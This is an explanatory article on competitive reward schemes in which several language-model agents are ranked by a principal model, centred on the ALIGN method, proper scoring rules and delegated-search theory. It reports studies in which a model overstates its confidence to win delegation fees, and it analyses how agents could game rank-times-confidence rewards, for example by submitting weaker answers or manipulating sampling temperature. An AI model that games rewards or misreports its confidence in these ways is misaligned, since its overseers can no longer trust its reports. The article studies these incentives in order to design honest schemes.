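# Competitive reward schemes for several language-model agents judged by a principal

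## One judging model and several competing agents

A competitive reward scheme for language models gives the same task to several models, called agents, and rewards each one according to how its answer compares with the others. Another model, the principal, sets the task, judges the answers and gives the rewards. The principal can also be a person or an online platform. These terms come from economics, where a principal delegates work to agents who may know more than the principal does and may want something different.

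A language model that attempts the same question several times will often give different answers, and these schemes offer a way to choose among them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed a simple vote, which samples many chains of reasoning from one model and keeps the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. In *ALIGN*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the vote with a contest. They tested it on school and competition mathematics, with three small open models as agents and a fourth model as principal. A simplified version of their setup makes a useful running example.

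### What the agents and the principal know

Suppose the correct answer to a maths problem is 12. Each of three agents works through the problem ten times to produce candidate answers, then submits one of them. The principal ranks the three submissions, and the system uses the top-ranked answer. The figures below are illustrative.

| Agent | Submitted answer | Correct? | Agent's belief that it is correct | Attempts that gave this answer | Principal's rank |
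|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | yes | 0.6 | 6 of 10 | 2nd |
| B | 15 | no | 0.7 | 9 of 10 | 1st |
| C | 9 | no | 0.3 | 4 of 10 | 3rd |

Neither the principal nor the agents have the correct answers, so the principal judges the three submissions on their merits as it perceives them. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the agents may know how the principal judges, but they do not see one another's submissions and afterwards learn only how they ranked. The experimenters do have the correct answers and use them to measure whether the scheme works.

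The principal sometimes learns the truth later, though often only in part. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a user who either hands a task to an AI agent or does it herself, and who finds out whether the agent could do it only if she hands it over. Similarly, in the running case, if the system uses B's 15 and the result fails, the principal learns something about B but very little about A. An audit, which checks a submission against the actual outcome, can supply the missing information if it also covers answers the principal did not choose.

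The table separates three quantities that people often conflate when they call an answer "good" or "confident". Correctness is a fact about the problem, so 12 is right and 15 is wrong whatever anyone thinks. The agent's belief is the probability it privately assigns to its own answer being correct. This belief can reasonably be 0.6 even though the matter is already settled. As Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the objective probability that a given answer is right is either 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which.

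The principal's assessment is the score or rank it gives an answer, which can differ from both the answer's correctness and the agents' beliefs. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reviews research reporting that language models grading without a reference solution tend to give wrong answers too much credit, and that they favour their own answers and answers in certain positions. Zhu and colleagues compared the principal's scores with how consistently each agent produced each answer. They found a loose positive correlation, averaging from about 0.16 to 0.51 depending on the agent and the set of problems.

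Whether a language model has beliefs is open to dispute, and "belief" here implies nothing about consciousness. There is some evidence that the word refers to something real inside the model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of declining to answer. The confidence they measured in the first round predicted which questions the models declined in the second. They then altered the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. It declined less often when they shifted the activations towards the pattern typical of high confidence, and more often when they shifted them the other way. They also found that the model's stated confidence and its output probabilities each captured only part of the internal signal. Experimenters therefore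 cannot simply observe the belief, and studies of incentives need a substitute for it. Arghal and colleagues tell the model its true chance of success. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record the model's confidence before any mention of payoffs, and acknowledge that this is a proxy.

### Three measures of confidence

A scheme that rewards confidence needs a number, and there are three usual places to get one. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods that need no extra training into the same three families. (*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) adds a fourth, in which the model judges its own finished answer.)

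The prompt asks the model for an answer and for the chance that the answer is correct. The number the model gives for that chance is its stated probability.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, score an answer by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so that long answers do not score low just because they are long. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes it as an advantage that such measures do not depend on the model's ability to describe its own uncertainty. However, the scores do depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang held the answers fixed and changed only that text, across five open models and four sets of questions. The average token score was 0.149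 after a bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

An answer's self-consistency is the share of an agent's repeated attempts that end in that answer. If *n* of *K* attempts end in answer *a*, the self-consistency of *a* is *n/K*, so agent B's answer of 15 has a self-consistency of 0.9. Computing self-consistency doesn't require access to the model's internals. A high value doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since a model can make the same mistake nine times out of ten. Zhu and colleagues used the most frequent of 16 sampled answers as a baseline, which was right on 62.8% of grade-school problems but only 13.2% of competition problems.

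The stated probability is the only one of these measures that an agent can freely choose. Writing 0.9 takes no more effort than writing 0.6, and whether the agent writes the higher number depends on what it stands to gain. Arghal and colleagues gave a language model the role of an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task, even if the task fails. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. The experimenters had given it the true odds, so a poor estimate cannot explain the overstated confidence.

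Someone outside the agent measures self-consistency by drawing and counting the samples. An agent in ALIGN, which rewards rank multiplied by self-consistency, therefore cannot claim a higher figure for 12 and can only submit a different candidate. An agent cannot simply announce higher token probabilities either, though a model can inflate them without any strategy. Damani and colleagues observed that a model that reasons at length has usually settled on an answer before writing it down, so the final tokens look nearly certain. Incentives can still distort both measures. Training that rewarded agreement among samples, for instance, could teach a model to repeat itself.

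### Paying for an honest probability

If the agent can report any probability it likes, the principal may try to encourage honesty with a proper scoring rule, which sets the reward so that the agent's expected reward is highest when it reports the probability it believes. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), such rules began in meteorology as a way to grade forecasts, and economists later adopted them to elicit people's beliefs.

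Some plausible payment rules reward dishonest reports. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers paying a weather forecaster the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. Under this rule, agent A, whose belief is 0.6, can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from an honest report and 0.6 from a report of 1, so it does best by claiming certainty.

The Brier score repairs this by squaring the error. Write *r* for the report and *y* for the outcome, with *y* = 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The payment is

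1 − (*r* − *y*)².

Agent A can now work out what each report is worth to it:

- An honest 0.6 pays 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if the answer is correct and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if it is wrong. The expected payment is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76.
- An inflated 0.9 pays 0.99 if the answer is correct and 0.19 if it is wrong. The expected payment is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.67.

The result holds for any belief *q*, because the expected payment simplifies to 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)². The report *r* appears only in the last term, which is zero when *r* = *q* and lowers the payment otherwise. Some authors treat the score as a penalty to be minimized. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives an expected penalty of 0.24 for the same belief of 0.6, which is equivalent to an expected payment of 0.76 here. Because the last term is squared, small lies lower the payment very little.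 Reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6 reduces agent A's expected payment by only 0.0025.

The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the score must be the agent's only reward, because an agent that also gains from being chosen may accept a slightly worse score to get chosen. Second, someone has to supply *y*. The principal in the running case does not know whether 12 is correct, so it cannot compute a Brier score without an audit. If it used its own verdict in place of *y*, an agent would get the best expected score by reporting the probability that the principal approves of the answer, rather than the probability that the answer is right.

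### Best response and Nash equilibrium

An agent's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest expected payoff while everyone else's strategy stays fixed. Suppose the principal ranks long, fluent solutions higher and rewards agents only for their rank. Agent A's best response may then be to submit its most fluent candidate solution, even if A estimates that its final numerical answer is probably wrong.

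A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. This makes the strategies stable, but it does not imply that the answers are good. If the principal reliably prefers 15 to 12, it can be an equilibrium for all three agents to submit 15.

### How a reward reaches a language model

The idea of a best response applies only to an agent that cares about its payoff and can act on it. A language model receives no money, so every scheme needs a mechanism to connect the reward to the model's output. The literature contains three quite different mechanisms.

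ALIGN adjusts each agent's choices through a procedure outside the model, without changing the model's weights. Each agent generates its candidates once. The procedure then keeps a table of probabilities over those candidates, draws one, records the reward, and shifts probability towards the candidates that have accumulated more reward. Each candidate's weight is proportional to exp(η*U*), where *U* is its accumulated reward and η controls the speed of the shift. Zhu and colleagues set η to 0.1 and run at most 20 rounds. The model does not need to understand the reward for the reweighting to work. The mathematics of learning in games fits rather well because the procedure is built to follow it, but reweighting can never produce an answer that was not already among the candidates.

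Another route is to tell the model the payoff in its prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends that the instructions for ordinary tests state how confident a model needs to be before an answer is worth the risk of a penalty. Zhou and colleagues held each agent's candidate and evidence fixed and varied only the payoff described to it. When the description rewarded selection alone, stated confidence was on average 0.218 higher than with a neutral request. The model still has to work out what the payoff makes worthwhile, and it may not. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues let language models compete as merchants in a simulated marketplace whose operator sees customer complaints but never the truth about the products. They describe the merchants as sensitive to the wording of their prompts and warn that a penalty designed for a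 perfectly rational seller may not influence them.

Finally, training builds the reward into the model's weights. Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. On questions that require combining several passages of text, its accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. The experiment had no competing agents or ranking, and the training needed thousands of questions with known answers, which a principal without an answer key does not have.

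A result obtained by one of these routes does not necessarily hold for another. ALIGN's table of probabilities settles near an equilibrium, but this is no evidence that a model would reach the same equilibrium when given a description of the game.

### The views and what divides them

Zhu and colleagues argue that competition improves answers because agents seeking a high rank will submit what the principal values, and the principal will have more to choose from. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) makes the more ambitious claim that a user can get nearly the benefit of a perfectly aligned model from several models with different misaligned aims, provided that some weighted mixture of those aims, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's own. Zhou and colleagues worry that any prize for selection invites exaggeration, and conclude that agents must be made to report their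 confidence truthfully before anyone relies on it. Their Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism (APSM) is a payment rule meant to do this.

A scheme could borrow from all of these views. How useful each one is depends on three questions. Does competition raise accuracy more than taking the same number of samples without a contest? What happens to the agents' incentives when the principal prefers 15 to 12? Do language models respond to such rewards as the theory assumes?

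## Rewarding an agent by its rank multiplied by its confidence

ALIGN calculates an agent's reward by multiplying its rank by the self-consistency of its answer, without using the correct answer. Whether the scheme favours correct answers therefore depends on how closely rank and self-consistency track correctness, and on which candidate the multiplication encourages an agent to submit.

### The procedure

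For each problem, ALIGN goes through six steps:

1. Each agent generates candidate answers by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds solutions one step at a time and returns more often to the partial solutions that look promising. Zhu and colleagues allow each agent 16 attempts, or roll-outs, with a maximum depth of five.
2. The procedure calculates the self-consistency of each candidate and treats it as the agent's own utility, meaning how much the agent would like that answer to win.
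3. Each agent submits one candidate, drawn at random from its table of probabilities. No rewards have accumulated at the start, so every candidate begins with the same probability.
4. The principal ranks the submissions. The top rank counts as +1 and the bottom rank as −1. With three agents and even spacing, the middle rank counts as 0.
5. Each agent's reward is its rank multiplied by the self-consistency of the answer it submitted.
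6. The procedure updates each agent's table with the exponential weights described earlier, and the agents submit again.

In the running case, agent B's wrong answer of 15 came first and had a self-consistency of 0.9, so it earns 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. Agent A's correct answer of 12 came second and earns 0 × 0.6 = 0. Agent C came last and earns −1 × 0.4 = −0.4. ALIGN never compares one agent's reward with another's, and a high reward only changes what the same agent is likely to submit next.

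The first step uses nearly all of the computation. On grade-school problems, one of the agents, a Mistral model, needed about 98 model calls and 145,000 tokens per question to produce its candidates. A round of the contest then took about 1.5 seconds per question.

### Why multiply?

Zhu and colleagues want each agent to balance its own preference among the answers against the principal's ranking. An agent rewarded only for rank would have no reason to stand by the answer its own reasoning usually reaches, while one rewarded only for self-consistency would always submit its most frequent answer and ignore the principal. Zhu and colleagues argue that the ranking steers agents towards well-justified solutions and makes them compete instead of duplicating each other's exploration.

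A sum of rank and confidence would also combine the two forces, but the economics of delegation gives a reason to use a product. An agent often benefits from its preferred option only if the principal accepts it. For example, an architect in a design competition gets to build her favourite design only if it wins. Her expected benefit from entering a design is the chance that it wins multiplied by how much she would enjoy building it. In ALIGN, self-consistency stands in for the enjoyment, and the principal's ranking determines who wins.

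The comparison is inexact in an important way, because an agent that comes last in ALIGN gets a negative reward, while an architect who loses the competition gets nothing.

### Confidence as a brake on pleasing the principal

Suppose that only two agents compete, so the only ranks are +1 and −1. One of the agents reached the same answer in 12 of its 16 attempts and a different answer in the other 4. Its common answer has a confidence of 0.75 and its rare answer has a confidence of 0.25. Write *c* for the confidence of the answer it submits and *p* for the chance that this answer takes the top rank. The agent's expected reward is

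*c* × [*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1)] = *c*(2*p* − 1).

Now suppose the principal prefers the rare answer, perhaps because its solution reads more fluently. The rare answer would rank first with probability 0.8, and the common answer with probability 0.6. An agent rewarded for rank alone would submit the rare answer. Under ALIGN, the expected reward is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for the common answer and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for the rare one, so the agent is indifferent between them.

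Weighting rank by confidence thus limits how far the agent will go to please the principal. The agent is three times as confident in its common answer, so it switches to the rare one only if the rare answer's expected rank, 2*p* − 1, is more than three times the common answer's. It never switches once the common answer has a two-thirds chance of the top rank, because that answer's expected reward is then 0.25, the most the rare answer could earn even if it were certain to win.

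The weight on self-consistency helps when the agent's confidence is a better guide to correctness than the principal's preferences, and does harm when it is a worse one. Agent B reached the wrong answer in nine of its ten attempts. If the principal had been good at spotting that kind of error, the weight would have made B slower to abandon the wrong answer.

### When the agent expects to lose

When an agent's chance of winning, *p*, is below one half, its expected rank 2*p* − 1 is negative, so multiplying by a higher confidence lowers its expected reward.

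Suppose the same agent faces a stronger rival. Its common answer would take the top rank with probability 0.4 and its rare answer with probability 0.3. The principal and the agent now agree that the common answer is better. But the common answer has an expected reward of 0.75 × (−0.2) = −0.15, and the rare answer 0.25 × (−0.4) = −0.10. The agent therefore does best by submitting the rare answer, which both rate lower.

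Confidence works like the stake in a bet. ALIGN requires every agent to submit an answer, so an agent that expects to rank low is like a gambler who must bet at bad odds and does best to choose the smallest stake. An answer that appeared once in 16 attempts has a confidence of 0.0625. Even if it were certain to come last, its expected reward would be −0.0625, which is higher than the expected reward of either other answer.

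This situation isn't rare, because the ranks in each round add up to zero. With two agents, whenever one has a better than even chance of winning, the other should expect a negative rank. With three agents and evenly spaced ranks, an agent should expect a negative rank when it is more likely to come last than first. When the models differ in ability, the weakest may be in this position on most problems, and its least-supported answers are the ones the principal would least like to see.

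Zhu and colleagues' theory rules out this behavior by assuming that an agent will not submit an answer if another of its candidates would be better for both the agent and the principal. They tested this assumption by collecting the principal's scores for all the agents' answers and looking for problems where such a candidate existed. The assumption held on 89.2% to 97.6% of problems, depending on the agent and the problem set, and they take this as support for it. Negative ranks need not have caused the failures on the remaining problems, since an agent that draws its submissions at random will sometimes draw a poor one. But the assumption does not follow from the agents' self-interest under this reward, which in some cases gives them a reason to violate it.

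Using ranks from 0 to 1 removes the problem. With two agents, the expected reward becomes *cp*. Neither factor can be negative, so an answer with both higher confidence and a higher chance of winning always has a higher expected reward. The table applies the two versions to both examples.

| Situation | Answer | Confidence | Chance of top rank | Expected reward, ranks −1 to +1 | Expected reward, ranks 0 to 1 |
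|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prospects | common | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Good prospects | rare | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Poor prospects | common | 0.75 | 0.4 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| Poor prospects | rare | 0.25 | 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.075 |

The change also affects agents that expect to win. The agent with good prospects was indifferent between its two answers, and it now clearly prefers the common one. The reason is that

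*cp* = ½*c*(2*p* − 1) + ½*c*.

Apart from the factor of one half, the new reward is the old reward plus a bonus for confidence. The rare answer now needs three times the common answer's chance of winning, which is impossible once the common answer's chance exceeds one third. The repair therefore makes agents defer less to the principal, which is desirable only if their self-consistency deserves the extra weight. Adding rank and confidence instead of multiplying them would also avoid the reversal and let the designer choose the weight on each.

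The proof of ALIGN's first theorem, which concerns how well the principal does when agents compete, in fact uses a reward in which losing is worth 0. It takes the agent's expected utility to be approximately

[(*U* + 1)/2]^*k*(*N* − 1) × *c*,

where *U* is the principal's score for the answer on a scale from −1 to 1, *N* is the number of agents and *k* is the number of candidates each agent has. The exponent *k*(*N* − 1) is the number of rival candidates. If a rival's score is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, (*U* + 1)/2 is the chance of beating it, and the power is the chance of beating all of them. This is the architect's situation, with a factor that never falls below zero. The theorem's reasoning therefore does not cover an agent that faces a rank of −1 and is trying to limit its losses.

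### If agents could state their own confidence

So far the confidence has been a measurement. Suppose that ALIGN instead asked each agent to state a number *r* between 0 and 1 and multiplied that by the rank. If the principal does not see *r* when it ranks the answers, the agent expects

*r*(2*p* − 1).

For any given answer, *p* does not change with *r*, so the expected reward is linear in *r*, with slope 2*p* − 1. It is therefore highest when the agent reports 1 if it has a better than even chance of the top rank, and 0 if it has a worse than even chance. For example, an agent that believes its chance is 0.6 does better to report 1 than 0.6. At exactly one half, every report, including the honest one, earns an expected reward of zero. The argument is the same for more than two agents, with the expected rank in place of 2*p* − 1.

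The same problem arose for the weather forecaster whose employer paid her the probability she had given to the weather that occurred. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) gives this payment as its example of a scoring rule that is not proper. If she believes that rain has probability *q* and reports *r*, she expects

*qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) = (1 − *q*) + *r*(2*q* − 1).

This is also linear in *r*, so it too pushes her to report 0 or 1. But her slope depends on the chance of rain, so her report at least reveals whether she thinks rain is more likely than not. The slope for an ALIGN agent depends on the chance of pleasing the principal. Its report would reveal whether it expects to rank well, which may depend little on whether it thinks its answer is correct.

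Making the reward nonlinear in the reported confidence *r* would not be enough to fix this. Subtracting *r*²/2 from the reward, for example, would stop the reports from being extreme, but they would then be forecasts of the agent's rank. An agent with a 0.7 chance of the top rank would do best by reporting 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, whatever it believed about its answer. Reward rules designed to elicit truthful confidence, such as APSM, need a term that depends on the actual outcome.

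### What sampling prevents

Because ALIGN measures confidence by counting samples, an agent can change its confidence only by submitting a different candidate. In the model that Zhou and colleagues study, each agent instead settles on its candidate before reporting a confidence, so it can choose only the report strategically. ALIGN's reward still favours high confidence above break-even and low confidence below it, but the agent has to choose among the confidence levels that its attempts produced, which are 0.75 and 0.25 in the example.

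This protection depends on who controls the sampling. An agent that controls it has an incentive to push its measured confidence towards 0 or 1, which it can do by changing the temperature. This setting determines how often a language model chooses less probable words. Lowering it usually raises the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer. Suppose this raised that answer's self-consistency from 0.75 to 0.95. With a 0.6 chance of the top rank, the expected reward would rise from 0.15 to 0.19, though neither the answer nor the agent's knowledge had changed. An agent below break-even would gain from raising the temperature, since more varied attempts would lower the confidence of whatever it submitted.

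The agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments could not exploit this, because the experimenters chose the temperatures and each agent had finished generating its candidates before the contest began. That could change if a company supplied one of the agents and profited from its rewards, or if someone trained a model on those rewards. The principal could prevent manipulation of the temperature by setting it and drawing the samples itself, but this would not help against a model that training had already made repetitive.

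Sampling settings can also distort the comparison, even if no one is trying to cheat. Zhu and colleagues ran one experiment with three copies of the same Mistral model at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Before the contest, the copies answered 33.4%, 30.4% and 33.0% of competition problems correctly, so accuracy did not follow temperature. But a lower temperature usually makes a model's answers more consistent. If that happened here, the copy at 0.6 would have tended to receive larger rewards and penalties than the others for reasons unrelated to its ability. Tree search can also affect self-consistency because it returns to branches that looked promising early on. If ALIGN counts an answer's share over the 16 roll-outs, that share partly reflects which branches the search revisited, and might differ from the share over 16 independent attempts.

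### Which answer earned the rank?

The update in the final step is ambiguous in a way that affects what the agents learn. In each round, an agent submits one candidate and receives one rank. As printed, ALIGN's update multiplies that rank by the confidence of every candidate in the agent's table, including those it did not submit.

Taken literally, this rule makes an update that does not depend on which answer earned the rank. If the agent submits its rare answer and comes first, a learning rate of 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 to the common answer's exponent and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 to the rare answer's. The agent therefore becomes more likely to submit the common answer, even though the rare one came first.

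After any number of rounds, each candidate's weight under this rule is proportional to exp(η*Rc*), where *R* is the sum of all the ranks the agent has received and *c* is the candidate's confidence. The most common answer therefore has the largest weight if the ranks have been good overall, and the rarest has the largest weight if they have been bad. An agent with three candidates at confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 could never favour the middle one, however much the principal liked it. The principal could influence how far the agent trusts its own confidence but could not recommend a particular answer.

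ALIGN's convergence result depends on regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by following some fixed strategy throughout. Calculating regret requires knowing how each alternative would have ranked against the answers that the other agents actually submitted, so Zhu and colleagues' proofs give every alternative its own utility in every round.

The table below compares the two versions, assuming that the same thing happens in all twenty rounds and that the agent starts equally likely to submit either answer. Each entry gives the final odds of submitting the common answer against the rare one.

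| Submitted answer and its rank | How the other answer would have ranked | One rank applied to both | A separate rank for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common answer, top | bottom | 73:27 | 88:12 |
| Rare answer, top | bottom | 73:27 | 12:88 |
| Either answer, top | top | 73:27 | 73:27 |
| Either answer, bottom | bottom | 27:73 | 27:73 |

In the second row, the principal consistently prefers the rare answer. An agent learns this preference if it receives a separate rank for each answer, but learns the reverse if it applies one rank to both. In the last row, the two versions agree, and both show the reversal below break-even, where an agent that would lose with either answer shifts towards the one it has less confidence in.

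An earlier scheme by some of the same researchers does not have this ambiguity. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asks several models to judge whether a generated answer is correct, and rewards each judge according to how its verdicts relate to those of the other judges. The update adjusts the probability of each verdict by the rate at which the judge's expected reward would change if it gave that verdict more often, so "correct" and "incorrect" each get their own value. This is easy because the reward is a formula applied to recorded verdicts, and the system can rerun the formula with a different verdict. A rank in ALIGN comes from a model's judgement, so the procedure has to obtain that judgement for candidates that nobody submitted.

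When Zhu and colleagues tested their assumptions, they submitted all the agents' answers to the principal and normalized its scores. Such scores are enough to work out how any alternative answer would have ranked. Another option is to credit only the submitted answer and divide its reward by the probability of drawing it. If the agent submits its rare answer half the time and earns a reward of 0.25 with it, the update would credit that answer with 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 when it is drawn and nothing otherwise, which averages to the right value of 0.25. In APSM, Zhou and colleagues similarly divide an audited payment by the probability of an audit. They note that this leaves the expected payment unchanged but makes individual payments more variable as that probability falls. Twenty rounds would give this variation little time to average out.

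Zhu and colleagues probably intended the version with separate ranks. In their appendix, they derive an update with a separate utility for each alternative and assert that it "precisely matches" the one in their algorithm. However, the printed rule conflicts with the proof, and their assertion does not establish which version produced the published results. The code they link to would show which one they used. Until that is settled, the convergence result should be taken to apply only to the version in the proof.

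### Twenty small steps

Under either version, the table changes slowly. The third row above shows an agent that would have come first in every round with either answer. Over twenty rounds, its common answer accumulates a reward of 20 × 0.75 = 15 and its rare answer accumulates 20 × 0.25 = 5. Multiplying the difference by the learning rate of 0.1 gives 1, so the odds are *e* to 1 in favor of the common answer, and the agent would still submit its rare answer about 27% of the time. If the two confidences had been 0.5 and 0.4, it would submit its rare answer about 45% of the time.

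The learning rate accounts for much of this. Zhu and colleagues set it in their proof to 1 divided by the square root of the number of rounds, which is about 0.22 for twenty rounds. At that rate, the same run of top ranks would move the odds to about 90:10.

The slow pace also limits the damage from the reversal below break-even. In the earlier example of an agent with poor prospects, the expected rewards per round were −0.15 for the common answer and −0.10 for the rare one. With separate ranks and a learning rate of 0.1, twenty rounds of average luck would raise the chance of submitting the rare answer from 50% to about 52.5%. The incentive to submit a worse answer would have much more effect in a longer contest, or on an agent that could immediately work out its best response.

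## The case that competition gives the principal better answers

Much of the case for competition comes from the theory of delegated search, which was developed before it was applied to language models. The theory studies how much a principal loses by letting self-interested agents search for solutions on its behalf. The principal cannot pay the agents, so its only power is to decide which solutions to accept.

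### One agent and a minimum standard

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies a principal with a single agent. One of its examples is a regulator that asks companies to propose a structure for their merger. The companies will propose the acceptable structure that suits them best, even if another would be better for the market, and the regulator sees only the proposal.

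In their model, the agent draws candidates at random, each with one value to the principal and another to the agent. The principal announces in advance which candidates it would accept, and the agent submits one. If the principal rejects it, both get nothing. The benchmark is the value the principal would get if it could see all the agent's candidates and choose the best one for itself.

Suppose the agent has thirty candidates, and the value of each to the principal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of the thirty is worth 0.97 on average. If the principal accepts anything, an agent with exactly opposed interests will submit the worst, which is worth 0.03 on average. If the principal instead accepts only candidates worth at least 0.89, the agent will have one about 97% of the time and will submit it, because a rejection would leave the agent with nothing. The principal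 therefore gets at least 0.89 × 0.97 = 0.86 on average, whatever the agent wants.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that for any distribution of candidates, and any conflict of interest between the principal and the agent, some threshold gives the principal at least half the benchmark. In the simplest case, the principal sets the threshold θ so that the agent has an acceptable candidate half the time. The principal then receives θ/2 on average, plus any excess above θ. Whenever a candidate clears the threshold, there is at least an even chance that no other candidate does, in which case the agent has to submit it. The principal therefore receives, on average, at least half of the amount by which the best candidate exceeds θ. Adding this to θ/2 gives at least half the benchmark.

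This argument comes from prophet inequalities, which concern a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each one immediately. If the candidates are in the agent's order of preference, the agent chooses like a gambler who takes the first prize above the threshold. The guarantee rises to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63% of the benchmark, if the candidates' values to the principal and the agent are independent and vary continuously. If the principal can also see how much the agent likes its proposal, it can set a higher threshold for the candidates the agent likes best. The guarantee then approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows.

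The principal would gain nothing from a more elaborate procedure, such as asking the agent for several proposals or a report on what it found. The principal could instead list the solutions that any such procedure might produce and announce that it will accept only those. The agent would then submit the same solution it would have steered the procedure towards.

To set a useful threshold, however, the principal has to know roughly how good the candidates are likely to be. A threshold of 0.89 is useless on a problem so hard that no candidate is worth more than 0.5.

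### Several agents and the fear of losing

*Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) shows that competition among agents can partly replace a threshold. Each agent submits one of its own candidates, and the principal uses the submission it values most. The winning agent receives its own value for that candidate, and the others receive nothing. The paper's example is a grant agency choosing among researchers who each have several possible projects and prefer some to others.

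Suppose first that the agents know one another's candidates. One agent has candidates worth 0.9 and 0.6 to the principal and would prefer to win with the 0.6. If a rival has a candidate worth 0.7, the agent must submit the 0.9 to be sure of winning. More generally, the agent with the best candidate must submit something at least as good as the runner-up's best candidate. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that the principal gets at least this much in every Nash equilibrium, without setting a threshold or knowing anything about the distribution of candidates.

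If three similar agents hold ten candidates each, with the same uniform values as before, the runner-up's best candidate is worth 0.92 on average, compared with the 0.86 that the principal can get from one agent with all thirty by choosing a good threshold. For uniform values, the expected shortfall from the benchmark is at most about 3.46/(*k*(*n* + 1)), where *n* is the number of agents and *k* is the number of candidates each one has, so it shrinks as either number grows.

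Delegation also saves work, because the principal examines three submissions instead of thirty candidates. If the principal examined only two of the three, chosen at random, it would be guaranteed only the best candidate of the weakest agent, which is worth about 0.84 in this example.

The guarantee also requires the principal to break ties predictably. Hajiaghayi and colleagues point out that if it breaks them at random, an agent may settle for a poor candidate that still has some chance of winning. A language model acting as principal might weaken competition similarly if its rankings change between readings.

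The agents in ALIGN do not see one another's candidates, so each must weigh a candidate's chance of winning against how much it wants to win with that candidate. Suppose that an agent faces two rivals with ten candidates each, and that both will submit whatever the principal likes best. A candidate worth *x* to the principal then wins with probability *x*²⁰, because it has to beat all twenty. A candidate worth 0.95 is about three times as likely to win as one worth 0.90, so the agent will submit the weaker candidate only if it values winning with it about three times as much. With a single rival, it would need to value winning with the weaker candidate only 1.7 times as much. An agent's own preferences therefore matter less the more rivals it faces, which is the most persuasive part of the case for using several agents.

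### When rivals do not help

Competition helps the principal little if one agent is much stronger than the rest. Suppose that this agent has candidates worth 0.95 and 0.05 to the principal and prefers the second, while its rivals have only candidates worth less than 0.05. It can win with either candidate, so it submits the one worth 0.05. The principal still gets at least the value of the runner-up's best candidate, but that value is below 0.05. Hajiaghayi and colleagues use a similar case to show that a principal who knows nothing about the distribution can lose nearly the whole benchmark, even in the principal's best equilibrium.

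Strongly opposed interests can do similar damage among equally capable agents that cannot see one another's candidates. Suppose all of an agent's rivals submit the candidates that are worst for the principal. In Hajiaghayi and colleagues' construction, the agent values a candidate that would then win with probability *p* at 1/*p*². Its expected reward is *p* × 1/*p*² = 1/*p*, which is higher for candidates that are less likely to win. The agent therefore also submits the candidate that is worst for the principal, so this is an equilibrium. With three agents that have thirty uniform candidates between them, the principal gets 0.16 on average instead of 0.97. These preferences are extreme, because an agent must value a candidate four times as much when the candidate's chance of winning halves. The same game might also have equilibria that are better for the principal.

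A principal who knows the distribution can protect itself from both problems with a threshold. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that a suitable threshold still secures half the benchmark when there are several agents, even if the agents don't know one another's candidates. ALIGN has no threshold and always uses the top-ranked answer, so it must rely on assumptions about the agents.

### ALIGN's assumptions and part (a) of its first theorem

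Zhu and colleagues make three assumptions:

- **Pareto-optimal play.** An agent does not submit a candidate if it has another that is at least as good for both itself and the principal, and strictly better for one of them.
- **Symmetric agents.** All the agents have the same number of candidates, with values drawn from the same distribution.
- **Non-negative alignment.** The value of a candidate to the principal is not negatively correlated with its value to the agent.

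The second assumption excludes the dominant agent, and the third is meant to exclude opposed interests. Zhu and colleagues say the two failures establish that these assumptions are necessary, but the failures show only that the principal can do very badly without them. The first assumption is hard to reconcile with ALIGN's own reward when an agent expects to lose.

Part (a) of the theorem compares one agent that has all the candidates with several agents that have the same total number of candidates and the same preferences. For any rule the principal could use with the single agent, there is a rule for several agents, each submitting one candidate, under which the principal does at least as well in equilibrium.

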